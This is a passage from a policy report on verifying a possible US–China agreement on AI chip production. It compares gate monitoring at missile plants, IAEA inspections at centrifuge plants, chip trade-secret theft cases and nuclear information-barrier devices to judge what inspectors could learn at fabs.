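Baker's scheme and others would apply the portal monitoring used at missile plants to chip plants. At Votkinsk, this monitoring relied on the missile's size. No SS-20 could fit in a vehicle shorter than 14 meters, so inspectors could let cars, vans and most trucks through without inspection. The rules at Magna exempted passenger cars from measurement at the side exits.

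There is no safe size limit for chips. The 30,000 dies that the imagined plant diverted each month would take up less than 20 liters as bare silicon, about the size of a backpack. A single car could carry them through a gate like the one at Votkinsk. Ten workers could also carry them out by hand, each taking 100 dies, or about 140 grams, a day. To stop this, foreign inspectors would have to search every employee, bag and waste bin every day, which INF inspectors never had the right to do.

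Russia built dozens of long-range missiles in the 15 years of START monitoring, while the imagined chip plant would ship about 5,400 chips a day, or one every 16 seconds. Inspectors could not examine each chip as they did each missile, but they could count sealed cartons and open a random sample. Chips that leave the plant outside those cartons are a bigger problem than the number of chips.

Chips are also harder than missiles to identify from outside. At missile bases, inspectors could tell an SS-25 from an SS-20 by the neutrons coming from its warheads, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes. Chips give off no comparable signal, and an X-ray of a carton might show only the size of the dies, which does not reliably identify the chip.

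A chip agreement could tolerate more error, though. One SS-20 leaving Votkinsk would have broken the INF Treaty, whereas a few hundred missing AI chips would hardly matter. Gate inspectors might still catch a truckload, which would force a cheater to move chips in small amounts, involving more people and increasing the risk that someone would talk. Gate inspections would therefore be a useful deterrent, but they could not support an accurate count of the chips leaving a plant.

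Staffing would be another difficulty. The US team at Votkinsk had 30 places, which had to cover interpreters, technicians and cooks as well as inspectors. If China had 20 to 30 plants to cover and each needed a team of the same size and makeup, the United States would have to send 600 to 900 people. The INF protocol capped each side's list of approved portal inspectors at 200.

Much of the INF procedure would still be useful at a chip plant, including advance declarations, a single exit for finished goods, random openings and jointly signed records. But the checkpoint would have to move from the outer fence to the doors of the fab and the packaging hall, where a material balance could reveal missing dies even if nobody saw them leave. The host would have to let foreign inspectors or their instruments into the plant, which neither superpower had to do at Votkinsk or Magna.

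## Uranium enrichment plants and their secret centrifuges

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already sends inspectors into uranium enrichment plants while the centrifuges are running. The centrifuges' design is a commercial secret and would also help a country build nuclear weapons. In this respect, enrichment plants are a closer precedent for fabs than missile plants are.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with up to 5%, and a bomb needs around 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium hexafluoride, a gas. Each machine raises it only slightly, so a plant pipes many of them together into a "cascade". *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) describes a reference plant whose cascades take natural uranium to 5%. Two more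 passes through cascades of the same kind would take it to 94%. A state could therefore make bomb material with a fuel plant's centrifuges by changing the pipes between them.

### The argument over access

IAEA inspectors were refused when they first asked to enter the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, which belonged to Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German consortium. A former IAEA official recalls the episode in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews by the American national laboratory PNNL. He says inspectors could work outside the centrifuge hall, but from there they could give no assurance that the plant was not diverting uranium or enriching it further than declared.

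According to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), disputes of this kind delayed a standard inspection method for more than a decade. The project began in November 1980. Its members were the six countries that held centrifuge technology (the three Urenco partners, the United States, Japan and Australia), along with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate.

In an American paper for the project, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) divided a planned plant into areas and assessed what inspectors could learn in each. Access to the floor of the centrifuge hall would give inspectors most of the information they needed, but would also expose the most technology. The team considered 290 combinations of purpose, place, instrument and type of access, found 84 worth pursuing, and condensed them into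 ten strategies. Some kept inspectors off the floor by putting radiation detectors on the roof, behind holes in the wall or on the overhead crane. The team rejected having a plant employee carry a camera around the hall for the inspectors, which would have been convenient for the host, because the employee could too easily film the wrong place.

Another option was to close the hall to inspectors and monitor everything that crossed its boundary, through every pipe and door, similar to portal monitoring at a missile plant. A 1985 IAEA guide calls the surveillance this would need "complex, costly and intrusive".

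The Urenco partners, allies who owned the technology jointly, struggled to agree even among themselves. By late 1981, Walker writes, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal for Almelo. The owners of secrets in a Taiwanese fab include TSMC, its customers and its American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers, so agreeing on access there could take at least as long.

### Visits at two hours' notice

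The project reached its conclusion in early 1983, after two and a half years of intensive study (Menzel, *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, 1984). Inspectors would do most of their work outside the halls but could also enter them without warning a limited number of times a year. According to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009), inspectors make 4 to 14 such visits a year and typically ask to be in the hall within two hours of giving notice. The IAEA bases the frequency on how long a plant would need to rearrange its pipes and then produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon.

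Inside, inspectors compare the pipes with an album of reference photographs. The album is sensitive, so it stays at the plant in an enclosure that both the IAEA and the national authorities have sealed. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces for traces of highly enriched uranium and point a radiation detector at the pipes. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, the project recommended a "go/no-go" test, in which the detector need only show whether enrichment is within the permitted range.

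Inspectors do not examine the centrifuges' rotors and bearings, which normally sit inside a casing. National authorities generally forbid video cameras in the centrifuge hall and seldom let inspectors take gas samples there, although the IAEA's criteria provide for such sampling.

Outside the centrifuge hall, inspectors weigh and sample the steel cylinders that carry uranium in and out, and seal the ones they have checked. Once a year they verify the whole stock. The IAEA's 1985 guide budgeted 116 person-days of inspection a year for a modest-sized plant. Only 12 of those were for unannounced visits to the hall, and the rest were for work outside it.

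Elsewhere on the site, a host can ask for managed access, which means inspection under rules that let it cover or withhold anything sensitive. UK Government (2012), describing an exercise in dismantling warheads, says the host must prevent disclosure and inspectors must avoid learning what they should not. At enrichment plants, according to Durst and colleagues, the host must declare in advance which access it wants to manage and why. It cannot use the rules to stop inspectors from getting credible assurance, and if it hides too much, the IAEA can refer the matter to its governing board. The agreements also bind the inspectors. The British one requires the IAEA to "take every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets (UK Government, 2024).

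Much of the protection comes from the design of the building. Durst and colleagues advise architects to run pipes overhead in plain view, color-code them, and shield any display that would reveal how the process runs. Chipmakers could do something similar at unfinished fabs, such as most of TSMC's in Arizona, by giving wafers a single exit that inspectors can reach without crossing the production floor.

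*Uranium Enrichment Safeguards*, a 2017 Los Alamos document, still lists unannounced visits among the IAEA's methods. But two weaknesses have become clearer as plants have grown.

Uranium is harder to account for at larger plants. *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) assumes an expected error of 0.2% in a plant's books. This comes to 13 kilograms of uranium-235 a year at the smallest plant it models and 236 kilograms at the largest, about three times the 75 kilograms that inspectors are supposed to detect. Chips are easier to account for because people can count them exactly.

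The operator of a large plant could also cheat between inspections. Goldston and colleagues imagine an operator who converts one of a plant's eight units, perhaps within days, and then makes enough material for about 17 weapons a month. The operator could tell the IAEA that the unit was down for maintenance. Goldston's team recommends permanent instruments that would prompt a visit when something looked wrong, since even monthly visits could come too late.

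### Brazil's screens at Resende

In April 2004, IAEA inspectors arrived at a new enrichment plant in Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, and found parts of the equipment hidden from view. Brazil said its centrifuges were up to 30% more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors could steal the design if inspectors saw them. The Arms Control Association reported that Brazil instead offered tests on the uranium entering and leaving the plant. The IAEA wanted to see more of the centrifuges to be sure nobody was diverting material to a weapons program.

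Brazil and the IAEA settled the matter partly by testing the restrictions. In October, the IAEA accepted them for a one-day visit by three inspectors, who were to judge whether the restrictions hindered their work, according to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004). The inspectors reportedly saw the pipes and valves, but Brazil kept other centrifuge components covered. IAEA technicians returned in November to check the plant's design, while Brazil was still refusing full visual access (Los Angeles Times, *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*). The IAEA soon accepted an inspection plan (Arms Control Association, 2005), and Brazil opened the plant in May 2006.

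With the screens in place, inspectors can still see the pipes and valves, so they can look for the rearrangement that would produce bomb material, which is the main purpose of entering the hall. But they have less independent evidence of the number and size of the machines, and so of how much uranium the plant could enrich. This matters because, as Boyer and colleagues point out, the 1983 approach already failed to address an operator who secretly fed extra uranium through the plant and removed the extra product. The IAEA later added random inspections to deal with this.

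The screens also left the machines' origin in question. Brazil called the technology entirely its own, but the Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* describes persistent rumors that the design came from Urenco or Pakistan. Similarly, the operator of a Chinese fab who covered machines to protect trade secrets might also be hiding smuggled equipment.

*Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), an article in *Science*, warned that the terms would set a precedent for Iran and other countries. Under a reciprocal agreement, the precedent would apply immediately. If SMIC could put screens around its machines, so could TSMC or Intel, and each government would have to decide how much concealment it could accept from the other before asking for any itself. A trial visit to one fab in each country, like the trial visit to Resende, would be a sensible way to test how much is tolerable before signing.

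### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

The most damaging known leak of centrifuge secrets came from a contractor's employee. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner, in May 1972. Within a week he visited the plant at Almelo without official clearance, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). His employers consented to this visit and many later ones.

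*Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, describes what Khan had access to. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge. FDO let him take documents home, where his wife helped translate them. Witnesses saw him in the production area with a writing pad, and it later emerged that he had asked colleagues to photograph drawings. By one account in the file, his clearance covered only "restricted" papers, but through a misunderstanding he also worked on secret ones.

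Security concerns led to Khan's removal from the centrifuge project in 1975, and he returned to Pakistan that year. He kept writing to former colleagues for information. The Dutch were slow to warn their partners, and in December 1979 a British member of parliament was still asking why they had said nothing for four years (Hansard 1979). A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison over two of the letters, but an appeals court overturned the conviction on a technicality, according to the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel.

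Khan had far better access than an inspector. He spent more days on the German documents alone than the 12 person-days the IAEA budgeted for a year of hall visits, and he read the designs, whereas inspectors look at pipes. His case is good evidence that secrets can leak even when inspectors are kept out. It is much weaker evidence that letting inspectors in is safe, because he left years before the IAEA had a method for entering the halls. A US–China agreement would also send a rival government's inspectors into some plants, and they might be trained to notice more.

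### How a fab differs

Inputs and outputs reveal more about an enrichment plant than about a fab. The plant splits its feed into a product and a depleted remainder, called tails, and the total amount of uranium-235 stays the same. If *F* is the weight of uranium fed in, *P* is the weight of the product, and *x* is the share of uranium-235 in each stream, then

$P = F \cdot \dfrac{x_F - x_T}{x_P - x_T}$

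The smallest plant in Boyer and colleagues' study takes in 923 tonnes of uranium a year at 0.711% uranium-235 and leaves tails at 0.34%. By conservation of mass, it must make about 73.5 tonnes of 5% product. Inspectors can measure all these amounts and enrichment levels from cylinders outside the cascade hall. No such law fixes the number of working dies on a wafer, so a material balance for a fab needs custody of the scrap. Enrichment plants offer a model for this, since they store their tails on site in hundreds or thousands of cylinders, many under IAEA seal. Neither balance would reveal uranium or wafers that entered and left in secret.

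A short visit to the production floor would also show less in a fab than in an enrichment plant. To make bomb material, an enrichment operator has to change the pipes, and an inspector with a photograph can see the change. A foundry can switch to AI chips just by using different masks. Inspectors would need to look at the wafers, and two hours may be enough to hide those. If SMIC mislabeled 450 wafers a month, as in the earlier example, three months' worth, or about 1,350, would be in the fab at any time, and they would fill only 54 boxes. Permanent counters and random sampling at the exit therefore suit a fab better than surprise visits, although visits would still help inspectors find hidden exits.

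Chipmaking is also a more complicated process than enrichment. Uranium stays in one chemical form throughout an enrichment plant, and the centrifuges all do the same job. A modern fab puts each wafer through hundreds of steps and replaces or moves machines as the process changes, so a photograph album would soon be out of date. Baker, writing about data centers, suggests that companies could tolerate inspectors near sensitive information because states did so in the nuclear case. His argument is weaker for fabs because their secrets are not contained in a single casing.

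Centrifuge secrets have stayed valuable for a long time. Arms Control Wonk (2006) reports that Pakistan gave up on one early Urenco design by about 1985, yet Western officials believed that parts exported in 2001 were meant for machines based on it. At around the same time, Libya was ordering parts for 10,000 copies of a second-generation Urenco machine, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*. Iran's basic centrifuge does about 0.8 units of enrichment work a year, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*, while Goldston and colleagues assume 50 for a machine in a modern plant. Old designs are still useful to a weapons program because it can make up for poor machines by using more of them.

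Chip secrets probably lose value faster for a company at the frontier, which has little use for a rival's old process, but a company that is behind can use them until it catches up. TSMC's 5-nanometer process is no longer its most advanced, yet SMIC, still at 7 nanometers, could learn a lot from it. Although some of that knowledge would be useless without the EUV machines that China cannot buy, the rest could stay valuable for years. Delaying the release of inspection records by a year or two would therefore protect a plant's order book much better than its manufacturing process.

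## Trade secret cases at chip makers and what inspectors could learn

Chipmakers treat almost everything inside their plants as confidential, which makes it hard to tell what an inspector could safely see. Theft cases are a better guide than the companies' own rules, because they show what competitors would pay or break the law to get. The most valuable item is usually the process recipe, a list of the hundreds of steps that turn a blank wafer into chips, with the machine and settings for each.

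### SMIC and TSMC's process flows

TSMC first sued SMIC in a US court in December 2003. According to TSMC's *Complaint* (2003), SMIC had hired more than 140 people from TSMC and its affiliates, ranging from senior managers to production-line engineers. Taiwan had already indicted a former TSMC quality manager for giving SMIC a fab's layout, information about its operations and process flows (the order of the manufacturing steps).

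In an email that TSMC publicized, a SMIC officer asked a TSMC employee to steal six process flows, along with process targets and equipment types, because "we need a lot of material to set up the new operation". TSMC also publicized sworn statements from former SMIC engineers, one of whom estimated that SMIC had copied 90% of one of its processes. According to witnesses in the South China Morning Post's *Chip rivals step up their court battle*, staff used the code name "BKM1" for TSMC's recipe, and SMIC kept TSMC's information on central computers that everyone could use.

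SMIC settled with TSMC in 2005 for $175 million, but TSMC sued again the next year, alleging that SMIC had broken the settlement and used TSMC's secrets in newer processes. In 2009 a California jury sided with TSMC on 61 of 65 trade secret claims, according to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*. The companies settled before the jury could set damages. An expert witness for TSMC had estimated the damage at about $1 billion (China Economic Review's *Taiwan semiconductor firm wins legal battle with mainland rival*).

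SMIC agreed to pay $200 million on top of the $135 million it had already paid under the first settlement (TSMC 2009). It also handed over about 8% of its shares. *Chip Makers Reach Another Court Settlement*, published by China's patent office (CNIPA), values the second settlement at $290 million, including stock and warrants. Together the two settlements were worth about $425 million, less than half of the expert's figure, and some of that was for the right to use patents.

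### Photographs for a toolmaker

The thefts of TSMC's 2-nanometer secrets benefited a Japanese supplier. Chen Li-ming had worked in a yield engineering unit at TSMC before joining the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwan subsidiary. Prosecutors said he wanted to help his new employer sell TSMC more equipment, and that the employer used the stolen information to evaluate and improve its etching machines (Taipei Times (2026)).

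Domino Theory's *Former TSMC Engineer Gets 10 Years for Chip Secrets Theft* describes how Chen got the files. In August 2023 a former colleague opened one on a laptop in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters, and Chen photographed the screen with his phone. In 2025 another TSMC employee opened a file remotely at home so that Chen could photograph it. A third, Chen Wei-chieh, used a borrowed password to get into the company database and sent him pictures of files on the 14-angstrom process, the generation after 2 nanometers.

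In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, and the two other defendants to three and two years. The Supreme Court rejected the two Chens' appeals on July 30, making their sentences final (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026). Tokyo Electron's Taiwan subsidiary said in May that it would not appeal its fine of NT$150 million, or about $5 million (Lee, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*, 2026).

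Because the fine is a penalty, it is a poor measure of what the secrets were worth. The court gave a better indication when it explained Chen Wei-chieh's sentence, calling the 14-angstrom process key to keeping TSMC's lead. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the 2-nanometer secrets reached anyone else.

Tokyo Electron makes etching machines and is a major supplier to TSMC, yet its employee in this case needed photographs of TSMC's files to learn how TSMC's process worked. An inspector who walked past the same machines would learn much less than the employee did from the photographs, which is one encouraging sign for inspections.

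In July 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors also indicted a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents, after an investigation into a suspected spy network with ties to the Chinese military (James (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*).

### Twelve handwritten pages from Samsung

In the costliest known leak to a Chinese memory maker, a Samsung engineer named Park copied out Samsung's process for 18-nanometer DRAM by hand in September 2016, when he was leaving to join CXMT. His notes filled 12 pages, according to the Korean journalist 채 (2026) in *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*. They covered equipment specifications, the order of the steps and ways to improve yield, prosecutors said in a Reuters story carried by the radio station 96.3 Jack FM.

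Much of what is known about CXMT's use of the notes comes from Jeon, a 28-year Samsung veteran who planned equipment purchases at CXMT. He testified that CXMT's first recipe was poor, but that after Park arrived the company quickly completed a 615-step recipe and hardly changed the order of the steps afterwards. In 2018 CXMT spent 1.5 trillion won (about $1 billion) to order all the machines for a production line at once. Jeon said no company would do that unless it was sure its recipe would work.

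Jeon had a motive to cooperate. He denied the charges at his first trial and confessed on appeal, and in October the court cut his sentence from seven years to five (이 (2026), in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*). Most of the other defendants say they knew of no theft and that Samsung veterans developed the process from their combined memory and experience. But investigators found photographs of Samsung's recipe on a server, and a comparison of the two companies' materials showed a 98.2% match, according to VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*.

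Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won developing the process. Prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone and the national economy tens of trillions. The development cost is probably the safest guide to the value of the process, since the estimates of lost sales depend on what CXMT could have made without the leak.

A smaller case involved packaging methods. A former SK Hynix employee in China printed or photographed documents from the company's server (Evertiq, *Former SK hynix employee jailed for leaking information to Chinese firm*, 2026). The employee leaked image-sensor secrets to Chinese companies while looking for a job, including at Huawei's chip unit, HiSilicon (Wang, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*, 2026).

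The case also involved hybrid bonding, which joins chips copper to copper, without solder. The Seoul High Court upheld the 18-month sentence but ruled that whether hybrid bonding was legally an "advanced technology" depended on the standards at the time of the leak (서울신문's *중국이 무섭게 추격하는데…SK하이닉스 비밀 빼낸 전 직원의 형량* (2026)). An agreement that listed protected technologies would face the same problem of timing, because a bonding method that seems ordinary at signing could be valuable a few years later.

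### What an inspector would learn at each level of access

The grades below are rough inferences from these cases, on the assumption that the inspector has some training in chip manufacturing. They distinguish between help to a rival chipmaker and help to a government choosing sanctions targets.

| Access | Visible on a visit | Needs files or long experience | Help to a rival chipmaker | Help with sanctions |
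|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Traffic, size of workforce, suppliers' names on trucks | What the plant makes and how | Very low | Low |
| Shipping dock | Quantities, chip models, customers | How the plant made the chips | Low | Moderate |
| Packaging line | Machines, main steps, rejects, markings on memory stacks | Temperatures, pressures, materials, causes of failure | Moderate | High |
| Clean-room corridor | Machine types, numbers and layout; idle machines | Recipes, settings, process targets | Moderate | Very high |
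| Production data | Monthly totals or full recipes, depending on the file | Making a recipe work in another plant | Low for totals, very high for recipes | High |

An inspector at the gate or dock would mainly learn commercial secrets, such as which customer is buying how many chips. The finished chips do contain clues about how they were made, but an inspector would have to take one apart to find them, and so could anyone who bought one. In its dispute with SMIC, TSMC bought a SMIC-made device on the open market, took it apart and found features strikingly similar to its own. Samples of chips not yet on sale would be more sensitive, so inspectors could examine new models on site and leave them there.

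A visitor to a packaging line could tell from the machines whether the plant uses solder or hybrid bonding, but would not learn the temperature and pressure that make the bonds hold. Yield would be easier to learn. The hypothetical plant described earlier assembles about 5,700 packages a day. It would reject about 280 of them at a 95% packaging yield and only about 60 at 99%, so seeing one day's rejects could reveal which figure was right. Scrap custody would reveal the yield even if the visitor did not see the rejects.

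Memory plants hold both kinds of secret. The recipe that CXMT wanted was for making DRAM wafers, while HBM also depends on how a plant thins, stacks and bonds the dies. Inspectors could avoid seeing most of these secrets by counting finished stacks where they leave the plant or enter a packaging hall. They would need to go further inside only to check that no stacks left by another route.

An expert walking through a fab's clean-room corridor could identify many of the equipment types listed in the SMIC officer's email, and could sketch the fab layout that the quality manager allegedly passed on. But the officer mainly asked for six process flows and their targets, which nobody can read off the outside of a machine. Counting the machines of each type would give some hints, because a process with more etching steps needs more etchers. Someone like Jeon, who had estimated equipment costs for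 Samsung, would learn more from those counts than a diplomat would.

That makes it hard to choose inspectors, because experienced engineers are best at noticing a hidden exit or a mislabeled batch but would also take away the most useful knowledge. Hosts could reduce the risk by turning off machine displays and keeping phones out, since Chen needed only a few seconds with a screen.

Even one page of production data could matter, since Park's notebook averaged about 50 steps a page if it covered the whole 615-step recipe. Inspectors need only totals to calculate a material balance. Those who follow individual batches should receive only the times at which each batch entered and left the fab, because a full batch history lists every machine the wafers visited, in order, which is most of a process flow.

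A year of monthly totals would still show how fast a plant's yield was improving, unless instruments reported only whether the numbers balanced.

Even a complete recipe takes years to use. CXMT began mass production of 18-nanometer DRAM in 2023, seven years after Park copied his notes, even with help from Samsung veterans. That was fast for a company that, by Jeon's account, started with no research facilities, but the delay suggests that a few corridor visits would not bring SMIC level with TSMC. The greater risk is that Chinese engineers who already had part of a process would use the visits to fill gaps or confirm which of several approaches TSMC had chosen.

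### Inspections as a guide for sanctions

American and allied companies mostly fear that inspectors would help Chinese competitors catch up. Because China's leading processes are behind, it has less to fear from imitation than from what Washington would do with the findings. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which the openness needed to prove compliance seems to make a state less secure. It calls this the central political challenge for some of the agreements it examines.

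Inspections could lead to Chinese fabs losing access to foreign tools. If American inspectors found 7-nanometer wafers at the SMIC plants that officially make 28-nanometer chips, Washington would have its best evidence yet for cutting those plants off. Inspectors might also confirm SemiAnalysis's report that a blacklisted SMIC fab and an unlisted neighbor operate as one plant.

The machines would show who supplies the plant. Washington could press foreign suppliers to stop selling or servicing their tools. It could also see which Chinese toolmakers had replaced foreign ones, and restrict the parts those Chinese companies buy abroad.

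Bottlenecks might be the most useful thing for inspectors to find. Idle machines could mean that a plant lacks spare parts, and a storeroom full of processor dies in a packaging hall could mean that it lacks memory. Outside analysts have to infer such shortages, but an inspector could see which one was limiting output that month, and therefore which export control to tighten next. Furnaces may be another example. The Korean business outlet Bizhankook reported that China was desperate to develop its own, and inspectors would see how far it had succeeded.

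Beijing could use inspections in a similar way, though with less leverage. American chipmakers buy some of their materials from China, and inspectors visiting a plant in Arizona could learn which of those materials had no ready substitute.

Inspectors don't need some of this information to count chips. An inspector who counts wafers at a door doesn't need to know who made the machines behind it, so the host could cover the nameplates, although an expert would recognize some machines by their shape. Covers could also hide smuggled equipment, so Washington would have to decide whether it wanted the inspections to count chips or to enforce export controls. Beijing probably wouldn't admit inspectors who were openly doing both.

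Memory is harder to separate from sanctions. If a Chinese packaging plant uses more HBM than Chinese memory makers declare, the true explanation may be that somebody smuggled it from South Korea. As a compromise, both governments could accept the quantity in the opening stock without asking where it came from, and require an explanation only for stacks that arrive later.

The agreement could also forbid either government from using inspection findings to design sanctions, but compliance would be difficult to check. If Washington blacklisted a fab three months after a visit, it could say that the evidence came from satellites or an informer, and Beijing could not tell whether that was true. A ban on new sanctions against declared plants would be easier to check and would give China a reason to declare more of them. But it would protect SMIC's best production lines from the controls meant to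 hold them back, so Washington would probably refuse. International inspectors who reported only discrepancies to the two governments might be more acceptable to Beijing, even at plants in China.

### Would staff leak the secrets anyway?

Supporters of inspection can reply that chipmakers already face a greater threat from their own employees, and the cases support this. The SMIC, Tokyo Electron, CXMT and SK Hynix cases all involved current or former staff, and the recipients were usually the thieves' new or prospective employers. CXMT offered Korean engineers at least twice their previous salary after tax, and some could earn up to 3 billion won, or about $2 million. A company that can hire engineers on those terms has little need for what an inspector could see from a corridor.

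In the dispute over CXMT's recipe, the prosecutors' account implies that CXMT needed written notes, while the defendants' account implies that it needed people with years of experience at Samsung. In either case, an inspector would have neither the notes nor the experience.

But court cases are a biased sample of leaks, because prosecutors can more easily prove that an employee copied a file than that a visitor remembered the layout of a room. The lack of foreign inspectors in these cases is also weak evidence of how they would behave, since none of the thefts took place at a plant that rival inspectors were visiting. Even a chipmaker with a serious leak through its staff has good reason to avoid another through inspectors.

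Inspections could also make leaks through staff more likely, which at a leading fab may be a greater danger than anything inspectors could see from the corridor. Chen got TSMC's secrets by asking people he already knew, and the SMIC officer approached a TSMC employee directly. Inspectors who visited the same plant every month would get to know its engineers and learn who was unhappy or underpaid, and they could pass those names to a recruiter.

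Hosts could make it harder for inspectors to get trade secrets from employees by rotating escorts, keeping production engineers away from visits and banning private contact. Employee interviews, which Scher and Thiergart include among their inspection methods, would need care. Inspectors could reasonably ask whether a plant had undeclared exits, but an answer about how it achieved its yield would give away part of what CXMT paid so much to learn. Inspectors' notes should stay at the plant until the host has checked them, since Park needed only a pen and a notebook to copy trade secrets.

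## Instruments that report a count without revealing the design

Inspectors can leak trade secrets because they can look around a plant, remember what they saw and talk to the staff. An instrument could do the routine counting instead, if it reported only the count. Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s, because readings that prove an object came from a warhead can also reveal how the warhead works. Their solution is the information barrier, a set of hardware and procedures that turns a sensitive measurement into a simple output agreed in advance.

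### Measuring plutonium in a closed container

The United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative in 1996. Both countries had plutonium left over from nuclear weapons, and they wanted the IAEA to confirm that none of it went back into weapons. Some of it still had a secret shape or composition, and converting it to other forms before inspection could have taken decades. Shea (2001), who headed the IAEA's office for the project, recalls in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the experts considered every possible measurement method and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw readings.

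They therefore designed a device that would compare its readings with public reference values and show inspectors only the results. It would answer three questions: whether a container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade (with less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239), and whether there is more than an agreed mass. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe how the device, known as the AVNG, should work:

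1. **Sensors.** The container goes into a shielded enclosure. A germanium detector measures gamma rays, which show the types of plutonium present, and a second detector counts neutrons, which help to determine the mass. Both run at once, so that secret readings stay in memory as briefly as possible.
2. **Shielded processor.** Simple computers in a metal cabinet analyze the readings. They have no hard drives. Their software is on chips that nobody can rewrite, and the readings are in memory that goes blank when the power goes off.
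3. **Threshold.** Another unit compares each result with the agreed value.
4. **Output.** The inspector sees a yes or a no for each question. One-way links keep everything else in the cabinet and stop anyone from sending commands in.

The operator controls the device with a few switches and must run a calibration and two other checks at startup. If anyone opens the cabinet during a secret measurement, a "watchdog" circuit cuts the power, which erases the readings.

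The device also has an open mode, in which inspectors can see all the readings from a plutonium sample that is not secret. The watchdog exchanges no data with the measuring equipment, so it cannot signal to the equipment which mode is on. This makes it harder to build a device that gives accurate results only during tests, though hidden software might still recognize a secret item from its readings.

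### Two demands that pull apart

The host has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure that its results are correct. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* calls the solution "equipment authentication," in which both sides approve a device that cannot acquire sensitive information and performs only the agreed tasks. This report calls it joint authentication because each side has to satisfy itself separately.

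Each demand makes the other harder to meet. If the IAEA supplied the equipment, Mayhew (2021) writes in *Verification Is Possible*, the host would test it by secret methods and, if it failed, might neither explain why nor return it. If it passed, the IAEA would have to check that the host had not altered it. Shea instead expected the host country to manufacture every device used on its territory. That would reassure the host, but he called authentication the IAEA's most challenging remaining task.

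Even routine testing is difficult. Inspectors normally check an instrument with samples they have measured independently, ideally taken from the stock they will inspect. They could not do this with secret plutonium, because measuring the samples would reveal the secrets. Langner and colleagues also report that the early prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see the diagnostic information. They suggested showing error codes to the host alone, but then the inspector would need assurance that the host was not tampering with the device while reading them.

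### What the prototypes achieved

American laboratories built the first prototype for a workshop at Los Alamos in June 1999. A second prototype, built a year later, checked six properties instead of three. Russia's VNIIEF laboratory then built the AVNG under a contract with Los Alamos, according to *Reference material manufacture and certification for the AVNG*.

By then the initiative was over. In 2002 the American and Russian governments declared that it had fulfilled its purpose, and they never negotiated agreements to put it into practice. In a later conference abstract, Shea says new administrations in both countries decided to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". Scientists from the two countries kept working on the AVNG anyway, and by 2010 they had demonstrated it to the satisfaction of Russian security officials, according to Mayhew. This is good evidence that a device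 can meet the host's demand, but much weaker evidence that it can meet the inspector's, because the IAEA would still have had to authenticate it.

Mayhew thinks the main problem was that political support ran out before the technical work was finished, and that the parties could probably have solved authentication with more time. That is possible, but the initiative had already run for six years. Shea still listed authentication as unresolved at a seminar reported in VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014).

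Britain and Norway tried a simpler device. They began in 2007 with a joint design, from which each country built a prototype. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the device as a germanium detector and a battery-powered box of ordinary electronic parts. The box showed a green light if it found the declared material and a red one if it did not, then deleted its data. Both prototypes worked in a mock inspection in June 2009, with radioactive cobalt standing in for plutonium. However, the host supplied the inspectors' equipment, and the exercise did not include authenticating it.

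In 2012 the team tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, which led them to improve the accuracy of the analysis. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes further tests on standard samples in 2014, but stresses that the device is a research tool and would be challenging to use in practice. One reason emerged in a separate exercise in 2010, when the host would not explain how the building and the containers were constructed, so the inspectors could not rule out that the host might fool a detector from outside. *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) reports that Norwegian researchers were still testing the method in 2021, on spent reactor fuel.

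Neither device has entered routine use under a treaty. The Trilateral Initiative lost its political backing, and the British and Norwegian project was never tied to a real treaty. The two projects show that engineers can build an information barrier, but not that rivals would rely on one. Even as allies, Britain and Norway took five years from the start of the project to a test on plutonium.

### Ways to check a device together

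The two sides can combine several methods of authentication, each of which covers some of the others' weaknesses.

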